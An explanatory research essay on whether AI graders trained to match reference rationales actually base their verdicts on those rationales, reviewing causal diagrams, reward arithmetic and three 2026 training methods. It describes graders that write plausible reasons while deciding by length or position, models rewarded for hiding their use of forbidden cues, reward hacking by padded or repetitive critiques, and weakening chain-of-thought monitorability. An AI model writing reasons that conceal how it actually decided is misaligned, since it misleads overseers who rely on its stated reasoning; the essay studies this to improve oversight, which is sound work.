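# Do AI graders trained to match reference reasons rely on those reasons?

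## How reasoning graders work and what it means to rely on a reason

A grader is a language model that judges the answers of other language models. Many researchers call it an LLM judge, after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its final output, the verdict, can take forms such as a score, a label, a ranking or a choice between answers (*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). Many graders also write a rationale, which is the reasons given for the verdict. Since early 2026, several research groups have trained graders with a reward for writing rationales that match those of a human or a stronger model. They hope these graders will judge for better reasons. But a matching rationale only helps with this if the verdict is based on it, and reading the rationale is not enough to tell whether it is.

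*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Answer A sympathises, tells the user not to be too hard on themselves, and gives three bullet points of advice. Answer B explains that public speaking anxiety is a common physiological response involving the amygdala, and recommends practice and exposure therapy. The grader picks A. Its rationale is that A's bulleted list is easier to scan than B's dense paragraph. The reference rationale, which the researchers compare with the grader's, also favours A, but because A shows empathy and B is clinical and insensitive. The paper calls this spurious correctness, meaning that the verdict is right but the rationale disagrees with the reference.

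Graders are mainly used to rank models on benchmarks and to provide rewards in training. In training, a model writes several answers, the grader judges them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the winners more likely. The grader's real reasons matter a good deal here, because the model learns to produce whatever drives the verdicts. If the grader's rationales cite bullet points but another feature determines its verdicts, the model will learn that feature, and people reading the rationales won't be able to predict it.

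The older kind of reward model writes nothing at all. To build one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, engineers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that outputs words, and add a layer that outputs a single number. Call that number r(q, y), the score of answer y to question q. The Bradley-Terry model then turns two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(q, A) − r(q, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

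The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. A scalar reward model like this is fast, but you can't tell from a score whether it tracks quality or mostly length or formatting.

A generative reward model is a grader whose verdict serves as a training reward. It reads the question and the answers, then writes text, which *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a critique paired with a predicted preference. Some graders write in a more structured form. The one that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* lists criteria, gives a verdict on each, and then gives an overall verdict.

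The evidence is mixed on whether writing out reasons improves a grader's verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran twelve graders on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with and without a request for rationales, and compared the verdicts with human preferences on five criteria. When the grader handled all five criteria in one call, rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points (on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A", "B" and "tie"). When it handled each criterion in a separate call, rationales lowered the score by 1.5 points. In the single-call setting, the three graders that most often failed to give a usable verdict gained 7.0 points on average, partly because more of their verdicts became usable, while six of the other nine got worse. Most of these graders could therefore judge about as well without writing any reasons, which means they can reach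 a verdict some other way, though they may still rely on reasons when they write them.

### Two routes to a verdict

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses causal diagrams to show the possible routes between the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. For a grader, these are the input (the question and both answers), the rationale and the verdict.

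In a causal chain, the input shapes the rationale and the rationale alone determines the verdict, so changing the rationale changes the verdict. In a common-cause structure, the input shapes both the rationale and the verdict, and neither affects the other. For example, a grader leans towards A on reading the answers, then writes reasons for A and votes for A. The reasons and the vote agree because both follow from that initial leaning. Bao and colleagues call this explaining, as opposed to reasoning. A bypass is a route from the input to the verdict that does not pass through the written rationale.

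Both routes can also be active at once, which Bao and colleagues call full connection. Language models allow this by default because each new word can draw on every earlier word, so a grader's verdict can draw on both the rationale and the two answers. A grader might therefore decide clear-cut pairs from the answers alone and use the rationale to help decide close ones. Reliance on a rationale comes in degrees and can differ from one case to the next. In Bao and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo fitted the chain on school-level word problems, the common cause on long addition and full connection on multiplication. Those were reasoning tasks rather than grading tasks, but they suggest that a single model's structure can vary by task.

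The term "bypass" comes from work on reasoning in general. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) use it in *Bypassing the Rationale* to describe models that write plausible reasoning while their internal computation seems to depend little on it. They found that the extent of this differs greatly between models and tasks.

The order of the text rules out some of these structures. A rationale that comes after the verdict cannot have caused it. Many grading prompts therefore ask for the explanation first and the label last, including the Arena-Hard prompts reproduced in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which also has a prompt that forbids any explanation. Putting the rationale first allows it to affect the verdict but doesn't guarantee that it will. The grader has already processed both answers before it writes its first word, and it may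 already favor one. Chen and colleagues describe how training could encourage this. If the reward depends only on the final verdict, a grader can pick the winner by length or style and then fit its judgments on each criterion to that choice.

The position of the label can also mislead. In the presentation example, the formal label comes at the end, but the rationale opens with "Response A is the better choice because" and gives its bullet points only after that. The bullet points therefore cannot have caused the opening choice. At most, they could have overturned it before the label. For models that think at length before they answer, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds a fourth part to the diagram, a thinking stage before the written reasoning. Such a grader may decide while thinking and then write the rationale as a report of that decision.

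One could try to close the bypass with the procedure proposed in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026). The grader first writes notes on each criterion, with cited passages. The procedure then locks the notes, and the grader must score from them alone. This removes the bypass if the scoring step can read nothing else. If the answers are still in view, the rule is only an instruction, which the grader may not follow. Even if the scoring step reads only the notes, an early leaning could still slant them.

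### Agreement, logical fit and dependence

People often say that a grader has "good reasoning" and mean one of three quite different properties.

Agreement with a reference is a relation between two texts, the grader's rationale and somebody else's. Logical fit is a relation between the rationale and the verdict: could a reader who saw only the rationale tell which answer won? Dependence means that the verdict would change if the content of the rationale changed, with the input held fixed. Bao and colleagues write the corresponding quantity for their three variables as

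E(Y | Z, do(X)) − E(Y | Z),

where Z is the instruction, X the reasoning and Y the outcome. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the reasoning instead of letting the model write it. Agreement and fit can be read off finished text. Dependence calls for evidence about what produced the verdict, usually from an intervention on the text or on the model's internals.

Each property can hold without the other two. The presentation example shows how, with some invented graders.

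A grader's rationale can agree with the reference without influencing its verdict. For example, a grader with a strong tendency to choose whichever answer appears first might see B first, write that A is kind and B is cold, just as the reference does, and then vote for B, even though its rationale favours A. Real graders have this tendency, though it is rarely so extreme. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, graders chose whichever answer came first, both before and after the answers were swapped, in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. People also produce verdicts that clash with their own reasons. *Judge AI* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which three human judges voted to reverse a conviction although their written reasoning pointed towards affirming it.

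Logical fit can occur alone if A comes first and the grader keeps the same habit. The grader praises A's bullet points and votes for A. Its rationale supports the verdict but doesn't match the reference reason, and rewriting the rationale wouldn't change the verdict.

In a stranger case, a grader's verdict depends on its rationale even though the rationale neither matches the reference nor supports the verdict. Suppose training has left a grader with a quirk where clinical words in the rationale push its vote away from the answer they describe. The grader writes that B is better because B names the amygdala, then votes for A. If we replace "amygdala" with "brain" in the rationale, the vote moves to B.

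That last case is contrived, but research has found a milder version. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines reasoning that reaches a wrong answer suggested by a misleading cue but never mentions the cue. To test whether the text still carries the cue's influence, the experimenters move part of the reasoning to a copy of the question without the cue. An answer can depend on written reasoning even when that reasoning omits the cue that prompted it.

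Mikhailov and colleagues showed people rationales without the question or the answers and asked which answer each rationale favoured. When the grader's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers identified the grader's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. The rationales therefore usually fit the grader's verdict even when that verdict was wrong. A high score on this test is little evidence that the verdict depends on the rationale, since a grader that quickly picks an answer and then defends it would also do well.

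The combination that matters most for training is mimicry, which is agreement and fit without dependence. For example, the grader with the first-position habit might write that A is kind and B is cold, but vote for A because A came first. Its rationale matches the reference and supports the correct verdict, so it receives the full reward for matching reasons.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

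In earlier work on explainable AI, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a similar distinction between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's decision. The paper notes that a system component trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. A grader that writes its rationale before its verdict is in a somewhat better position, because the rationale can at least influence the verdict, but learning to write like people does not by itself ensure that it will.

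Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality or human-provided correct labels, because both bring in people's ideas about what the model should have done. An explanation's usefulness doesn't establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, since the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system decides. This argument seems right, and it applies to reference rationales too. When a grader's reasons match a human's, that is evidence of their quality by human standards, but it doesn't show that the grader relied on them.

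Dependence is narrower than faithfulness. A verdict may depend on a rationale that omits other reasons for the verdict, as the medical example suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful and ask for a graded measure instead, but researchers still haven't agreed on one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

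The vocabulary makes this harder to follow. Lai and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement with a reference, though the word suggests dependence. Their Fidelity Score is the share of cases in which the verdict is correct and a second model, the meta-judge, accepts that the rationale matches the reference. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an older usage, in which fidelity is how well an explanation that can itself make predictions reproduces the original model's decisions. Chen and colleagues report that their method improves "intermediate faithfulness", based on comparisons of the grader's criteria and small verdicts with references derived from human feedback.

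Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In one of their cases, a user wants short adverts for a product called Tips, and two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both choose the answer that human experts chose. o3's reasons cover three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's cover none and praise things like emoji. In AI safety, "deceptive alignment" usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide other goals, but nothing in this case implies an intent to deceive. The comparison also doesn't show which reasons, if any, produced either verdict.

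The definition in Tapwal and colleagues' paper runs almost opposite to dependence. They formalise a faithful explanation as one that makes no difference to the distribution of verdicts once the evidence is given:

Pr(verdict | evidence, explanation) = Pr(verdict | evidence).

This condition is meant to catch explanations that carry outside influences, such as a label naming the source of a text. But a grader that ignores its own rationale can easily pass it, while one whose verdict follows a rationale that varies from run to run would fail.

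## What a reward for matching reasons can and cannot tell apart

A matching reward is a number calculated from the two answers, the grader's rationale and verdict, the reference rationale and the correct label. If two graders write the same rationale and verdict for a pair of answers, they get the same reward, even if one based its verdict on the rationale and the other ignored it. To tell them apart, the reward would need the verdict each grader would have given with a different rationale, which hasn't been generated when the reward is calculated.

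### Two graders with the same reward

Two hypothetical graders each write reasons that match the reference reasons on 60% of pairs. Grader M bases its verdict on its reasons, and the verdict is correct whenever they match the reference. Grader B (for bypass) writes its reasons and then picks the longer answer regardless of them. A grader earns one point if its reasons match and its verdict is correct, and nothing otherwise.

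If the label always favours the longer answer, both graders average 0.60 points per pair, so training favours neither. If length agrees with the label on only 90% of pairs, and B is just as likely to match the reference reasons on the other 10%, B earns 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, only a tenth less. If length were no better than a coin toss, B would earn 0.30. So training favours dependence on the reasons only where the shortcut fails.

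Even that small penalty depends on B writing its reasons independently of its vote, which would be odd behaviour. B would match the reference reasons on 60% of the pairs it gets wrong, for example by calling one answer kind and the other cold and then voting for the cold one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that real graders rarely match human reasons when their verdict is wrong. That is evidence against graders like B, but not against a grader that picks the longer answer first and then writes reasons for its choice, because such a grader might match only when it has picked correctly. If it still matches on 60% of all pairs, or two-thirds of the pairs it gets right, its reward is 0.60, the same as M's, even though length misleads it on one pair in ten.

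Swapping the reasons separates M from all of these graders. We can take 100 pairs on which a grader matched the reference and voted correctly, replace each rationale with one that argues for the other answer, and have the grader produce only its verdict on the unchanged answers. M changes its vote on all 100 pairs, while B and the grader that picks first and justifies afterwards change none. This test works even when length always predicts the right answer and the graders earn equal rewards. A real grader would probably change some of its votes, and the share it changes is a rough measure of how much it depends on its rationales.

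Ordinary training already contains something close to this test. A grader usually makes several attempts at the same pair of answers, and its rationales differ by chance. If the verdict changes with the rationale, something in the text is affecting the verdict, since the answers stay the same, though it may only be an opening phrase such as "Response A is better". But the reward scores each attempt separately, so a grader gets no credit for this pattern.

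The way training turns rewards into updates also matters. Wang and colleagues use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same pair. When the longer answer is the worse one, grader B picks it every time and every attempt scores zero, so the pairs that could correct B leave it unchanged. Real graders are less rigid, and if one attempt in eight happens to follow its reasons to the correct verdict, its reward is well above the average and training reinforces it strongly. However, GRPO gives every word in that attempt equal credit, so the grader might learn to use its reasons, or it might learn some other cue that picks the right answer on that pair.

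B does better still if the reward also gives credit for a correct verdict without a match, as Wang and colleagues' reward does. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a match adds another, and M guesses right on half of the pairs where it doesn't match. M then averages 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40 points and B averages 0.90 + 0.54 = 1.44, so training would favour B.

A reward based on text can also discourage a grader from admitting a shortcut. A grader that wrote "I chose this answer because it is longer" wouldn't match any sensible reference. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, studied a similar incentive outside grading. They gave a language model math problems with a block of solved examples that included each problem's solution, and told it not to use the solutions. A reward model gave correct responses high scores when they didn't mention the solutions and lower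 scores when they admitted using them. In a second task, the model had to choose pronouns without relying on stereotypes about professions. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 16 responses instead of a single one, stereotyped choices rose from 56.9% to 73.1%, while admissions of bias rose only from 22.9% to 32.6%.

To fix this, they gave the reward model information that the response lacked. They ran the model again without the forbidden cue. If its answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the cue, and then scored it. This reduced misleading explanations in both tasks. One could do the same for graders, for example by running each pair again with the lengths evened out, though this takes more compute.

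### Learning by copying

Graders can also learn to write reasons by supervised copying, in which they are trained to predict a reference text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which is high when the grader gives the correct next token a low probability. A rationale can be hundreds of tokens long, while a verdict can be only one or two, so a falling loss mostly shows that the grader is getting better at predicting rationales.

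Suppose the rationale has 300 tokens and the verdict has one. At first, the rationale loss averages 1.5 per token, and the grader's verdict is a coin toss, which gives a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Training then cuts the rationale loss to 1.0 per token but leaves the verdict a coin toss. The average loss over all 301 tokens falls from 1.497 to 0.999. If the grader had also learned to predict every verdict perfectly, the average would have been 0.997, a difference too small to notice on a chart of the loss.

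Tracking the verdict's loss separately would show whether the grader had learned to predict the label, but not how. In the training texts, the reference rationale and the label almost always favour the same answer, so the grader could predict the label from the rationale, from the two answers or from both. Because training includes few or no cases where the rationale and the answers suggest different labels, only a test like the swap would show what the grader does in those cases.

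No experiment on graders seems to have tested this directly, but Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, showed that a model can learn another model's decisions without copying its reasoning. They trained small models on a stronger model's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. When the small models were then allowed to reason, they did so in their own style while acting like the stronger model. This doesn't show that they ignored their own reasoning. After the training, one of them, Qwen3-4B, completed 18% of tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark for AI agents, up from 7%. Adding short summaries of the stronger model's reasoning to the training texts raised its success rate to 35%, which suggests that reasons can also help.

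### Why a grader might use its reasons anyway

These points concern only what the training signal permits. A grader may still learn to do what its designers hoped, and there are good reasons to expect that many will.

The rationale is in the grader's context when it produces the verdict. If the rationale calls one answer kind and the other cold, the verdict is close to obvious, and language models learn in pretraining to continue a text consistently. Training the grader to copy reference rationales may strengthen this habit, because the reference rationale predicts the label very reliably in the training texts, probably better than answer length does.

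Good reasons can also make the correct verdict easier to reach. Suppose one of two long answers contains an arithmetic error. A grader that writes out the sum can see which answer is wrong, while a grader that writes nothing has to find the error and weigh it in a single step. Training that rewards correct verdicts should therefore favour rationales that help produce them. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly describes written reasoning in general as an intermediate representation "learned in service of producing the model's output".

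The recent history of language models supports this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, where length is the time a person would need. That length has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. The two trends separate after GPT-4, which Redwood attributes to most capability gains since then having come from written-out reasoning. Graders built on these models therefore probably get some benefit from what they write.

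Finally, grader B has more to learn than grader M, because a bypass has to be learned too. To match the reference on 60% of pairs, B must notice that an answer is cold and say so. Most of the judging is then done, and M has only the trivial last step of voting according to its reasons. B must instead learn a second way of reaching a verdict and keep its vote from following its own reasons. Under the simple reward in the example, B gets no extra reward for doing this.

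This argument is strong for a grader that learns everything from scratch, but graders start as pretrained models, which may already lean towards longer or better-formatted answers, and some have already been trained on verdicts alone. They may therefore be reaching verdicts without relying on their written reasons before training with the matching reward begins. The easiest way to earn the new reward could then be to keep choosing verdicts in the same way and write better justifications.

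### What decides between them

Whether a grader relies on its reasons probably depends most on how hard it is to judge without writing them out. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that on simple tasks, which a model can handle by pattern-matching in a single step, its early internal states may already capture a rough gist. A grader that can judge this way has little need for its rationale.

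Many grading tasks may be like this, at least for small models. Wang and colleagues compared graders on seven benchmarks. Three scalar reward models with about 8 billion parameters, which write nothing, averaged between 65.7% and 68.7%. Two 7-billion-parameter graders that write reasons but were trained only on verdicts averaged 57.6% and 59.0%. Wang and colleagues' grader of that size, trained to match human reasons, reached 64.8%. At 32 billion parameters, their grader scored 73.0%, slightly above a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. These models differ in their training data and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing. But like Mikhailov and colleagues' comparison of verdicts with and without rationales, it shows that a grader could realistically bypass its written reasons.

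*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks for which a model needs written reasoning from tasks for which it doesn't. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise by counting written reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model would give that answer less than 1% of the time without it. Written reasoning rarely meets this standard when a grader chooses between two answers, since a guess is right half the time. For the reasoning to be necessary, the grader would have to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time without it.

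Even when a model needs written reasoning to reach an answer, other influences on the answer can bypass that reasoning. In one of Bürger and colleagues' examples, a model diagnosing a patient has to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can then take the patient's age into account without mentioning it. To test for such influences, Bürger and colleagues compared how often a model reached a diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which written reasoning was necessary, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A grader might likewise need to write out a calculation to check two solutions and still let their length influence its final vote, which would make it partly M and partly B.

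Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate text prediction. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. A LessWrong post by draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's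 own pre-release tests, several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

A finding that one grader depends on its written reasons may therefore not hold for its successor. An older grader may have needed to write out a comparison that a newer one can make while reading the answers. Greater control over written reasoning could also matter, because a matching reward trains a grader to produce reasons of a particular kind. Redwood's figures suggest that writing out reasoning still helps a lot on long, difficult tasks, so graders of very hard work may continue to rely on it.

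The 90% in the example is an invented figure, and the real reliability of a shortcut will vary between datasets. Preference labels make shortcuts especially useful because there are only two possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues contrast this with mathematics, where a model can rarely reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning because there are so many possible answers. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tried to detect whether models had relied on hints. Their success depended more on the task, including whether the correct answer constrains the reasoning behind it, than on whether the model reasoned in text or in hidden states. A verdict between two answers constrains the reasons very little, because almost any strength of the chosen answer could support it.

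Varied data should make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose that a third of the pairs are chat answers, where judging by length is right 90% of the time, and the rest are code and mathematics, where it is right half the time. B's average reward drops to 0.38, while M's is still 0.60 if it matches equally often on all three. Code and mathematics may have their own shortcuts, but B would have to learn each one separately, while M can use its reasons in the same way everywhere. This suggests that varied training would make a grader depend more on its reasons, but that is an inference from the example, not an experimental result.

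Varied data would be much less effective against a more capable bypass. A grader might judge the quality of both answers well before writing anything, then write reasons for its choice that match the reference. Its silent judgment would stay accurate across chat, code and mathematics, so it could earn as much reward as M in all three. Swapping its reasons would still not change its verdicts.

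## How graders are trained to match reference reasons

In early 2026, three research teams published methods for training graders to match reference reasons. Zongqi Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* in January. In February, Binghai Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University released *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, and Lai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun released *R-Align*.

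All three teams wanted to fix graders that reach the right verdict but give poor reasons for it. Zongqi Wang and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing graders' reasons with human ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts, and a 7-billion-parameter grader trained only on verdicts gave them for 44%. The three teams' methods differ in whose reasons they use as references and in how they score and reward a match.

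### Where the reference reasons come from

All three methods use HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two answers and write down their reasons. In one example, a user asks whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers, is told there is no evidence that she did, and replies that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted it. Answer 1 suggests that Geoffrey Howe, one of the ministers, may have called himself "mesmerized" by her. Answer 2 says that no source supports the claim. One of the three annotators preferred answer 2 because it was less subjective. The other two objected that there was no evidence for the "mesmerized" remark.

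Zongqi Wang and colleagues use human comments without editing them. Only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs have such comments. For the rest, they train a second model to estimate how well a rationale would have matched a human comment.

Binghai Wang and colleagues first have GPT-5 turn the comments into a checklist of separate reasons. They tell it to keep only specific problems with an answer, merge duplicates, and drop anything vague or contradictory. From the Thatcher comments, it extracted three problems with answer 1: the unsupported remark, the failure to refute the hypnosis claim directly, and an irrelevant digression about metaphors. It dropped the comment about subjectivity. The researchers checked 93 checklists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

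A checklist can also include problems with the winning answer. In the case of the adverts for Tips, one of the four human reasons is that the winner leaves out the idea of playing in advance. A grader that points this out matches the reference but gives a reason against its own verdict, so even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that every reason supports the verdict.

Lai and colleagues use references written by Gemini 3 Pro, a later Google model. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the three human reviews of each pair into one. They instruct it to accept the reviewers' findings as fact and to side with the majority. Most of the other training pairs have only a label marking the better answer, so Gemini sees the label and explains why that answer won. They instruct it "not to decide the winner yourself", and if it finds no material difference between the answers, it must explain how minor factors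 such as tone, brevity or formatting justify the label.

These references are after-the-fact justifications, because the verdict is fixed before Gemini writes them. They can still be good reasons, since knowing that an answer is wrong makes its error easier to find. A grader may learn something useful from seeing that error explained. But Gemini has to justify the label even if it is mistaken or reflects somebody's taste. The instruction about formatting also means that Gemini could praise bullet points in some references, as the grader in the presentation example did. That grader's rationale would have counted as a match with such a reference.

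Human annotators may also pick a verdict by feel and justify it in their comments later, but at least they choose the verdict themselves.

Researchers start from labels because labelled pairs are plentiful and human comments are expensive. *RationalRewards* (2026), which covers graders of AI-generated images, also recovers rationales from known preferences, filters them for consistency, and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. Li and colleagues use the human comments more directly. They have another model build scoring criteria from the points people made, then train a "Meta-Critic" that applies such criteria to pairs with only a label.

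### How the methods score a match

Zongqi Wang and colleagues have a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, count the key arguments in the grader's rationale and in the human one. A key argument is a reason strong enough to justify the choice by itself. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer. If the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, that error is the only reference argument that counts. The score, called F1, combines two proportions:

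precision = matched arguments / key arguments in the grader's rationale

recall = matched arguments / key arguments in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rationale passes if its F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the reference lists only one fatal error. A grader that names the error and one other key argument has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it passes. If the grader adds a third argument, its F1 drops to exactly 0.5 and it fails, even though it found the fatal error.

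The researchers penalised extra arguments because, when they first rewarded recall alone, the grader learned to write as many criticisms as it could. Its training reward went up while its benchmark performance went down. F1 removed that incentive, but in longer training runs the grader began repeating the same criticism. Its rationales grew very long, and its matching reward rose while its verdicts became less accurate. The researchers then changed GPT-5-mini's instructions so that a repetitive rationale scores zero.

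For the 127,807 pairs without human comments, the score comes from MetaRM, a copy of the grader converted into a scalar reward model. MetaRM reads the question, both answers and the grader's rationale, and learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict the reward that a human reference would have produced. The researchers keep updating it while the grader trains, because a frozen version became less accurate as the grader's writing changed. They couldn't just use an outcome reward for these pairs, because in a smaller experiment, matching rewards on half the data and outcome rewards on the other half worked worse than outcome rewards throughout.

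On most of its training pairs, then, the grader gets its bonus for reasons that MetaRM predicts a human would agree with, without any comparison to a reference. MetaRM's predictions might depend on whether the reasons are right, or on features that often accompany right reasons, such as specific wording or a severe tone.

Binghai Wang and colleagues ask the grader to list its reasons from most to least important before giving its verdict. An evaluator model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the list covers each human reason. Vague statements score zero, and each of the grader's reasons can match only one human reason, so one broad complaint can't earn credit more than once. In a creative-writing example, people complained that a story confusingly named two characters Hinata, one of them a dragon. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the story "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25 for that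 complaint. The model missed the other two human complaints, so its overall score was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%.

That overall score, which the paper calls rationale consistency, is used to evaluate finished graders, and every grader must then give the same number of reasons. For training, the researchers use average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons:

AP = (1 / H) × Σ P(k) × m(k)

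Here H is the number of human reasons, P(k) is the share of the grader's first k reasons that match, and m(k) is 1 if reason k matches and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over the grader's whole list.

Suppose people gave four reasons, and the grader's first and third reasons match two of them. P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3, so average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. Recall is 2/4 = 0.50. If the two matching reasons came fourth and fifth instead, recall would still be 0.50, but average precision would fall to (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The grader therefore scores higher when it lists matching reasons first.

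However, average precision doesn't penalise irrelevant reasons at the end of the list. If the grader in the example added twenty irrelevant reasons after its first three, its average precision would stay at 0.42, while its F1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.15. Training doesn't limit the number of reasons, so a grader could still gain a little by adding more in the hope that one matches. The gain is smaller than with recall, because a match far down the list adds very little to the score.

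Lai and colleagues use a meta-judge that makes a yes-or-no decision about each of the grader's rationales. It picks out the factors that decided the verdict in the reference and checks whether the rationale explicitly names them. It must reject vague statements, such as that one answer is more detailed, and rationales that omit key errors or include invented reasons. A yes-or-no decision is easy to understand, but it gives no partial credit.

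The same decision underlies the paper's three measures of a grader. Label accuracy (L) is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is right, and the rate of spurious correctness (S) is the share of those right verdicts whose rationale the meta-judge rejects. The Fidelity Score, or F-Score, which has no connection with F1, follows from these two:

F-Score = L × (1 − S)

The larger of the two graders that Lai and colleagues trained with R-Align was right on 76.3% of HelpSteer3 pairs. However, 29.2% of those right verdicts (22.3% of all pairs) were spurious, meaning that the meta-judge rejected the grader's reasons. The paper reports an F-Score of 54.0%, which is the share of pairs with a right verdict that was not spurious (0.763 × 0.708).

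### How the score enters the reward

All three methods pay for matching reasons only when the verdict is right. They differ in what a right verdict earns without a match.

| Verdict | Reasons | Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Binghai Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Match | 1 + λ | Average precision, up to 1 | 1 |
| Right | No match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

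In Zongqi Wang and colleagues' method, λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus for matching reasons. An output in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. They also tried giving the bonus when the verdict was wrong, but the grader's average accuracy across their benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 62.8%.

Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the average precision by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. The grader in the worked example would earn 0.42 with a right verdict and nothing with a wrong one. The researchers compared this with adding the two parts:

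R = λ × AP + (1 − λ) × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

With λ at 0.8, the same reasons followed by a wrong verdict would earn 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.33, while a right verdict with no matching reasons would earn only 0.20. The grader can get either part of this reward without the other, so training puts less pressure on its reasons and verdict to agree.

The results fit this explanation. The grader's rationale contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases under the added reward, 7.8% when the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, and 0.9% under multiplication. Yet the grader trained with the added reward was slightly more accurate, averaging 85.5% on two benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for multiplication.

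This is some of the most useful evidence in the three papers, because it shows that a grader can learn to write matching reasons without learning to vote for the answer those reasons support. When the reasons and the verdict conflict, something other than the plain meaning of the reasons must have influenced the verdict, most likely the grader's own reading of the answers. Multiplying the two parts nearly eliminates these contradictions, but this only shows that the verdicts are more consistent with the reasons, not that they depend on them.

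### When several reasons are valid

Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. In the presentation example, a grader might choose answer A because it gives the user something to do that evening. The reference cites empathy, so a strict meta-judge would reject the grader's reason, and R-Align would give the grader no reward, just as if it had chosen B. To get the reward next time, the grader could learn to judge by empathy, or keep judging by usefulness but write about empathy. Strict matching can therefore encourage a grader to mimic the reference even when its own reason was good.

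Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalise valid alternative reasons, but they consider this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one because strong models rarely have their reasons rejected. OpenAI's GPT-5, when allowed to think before answering, had a spurious correctness of 3.4% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that includes factual and mathematical questions. They conclude that when preference data is good, the logic behind a verdict is objective enough for capable models to converge on it.

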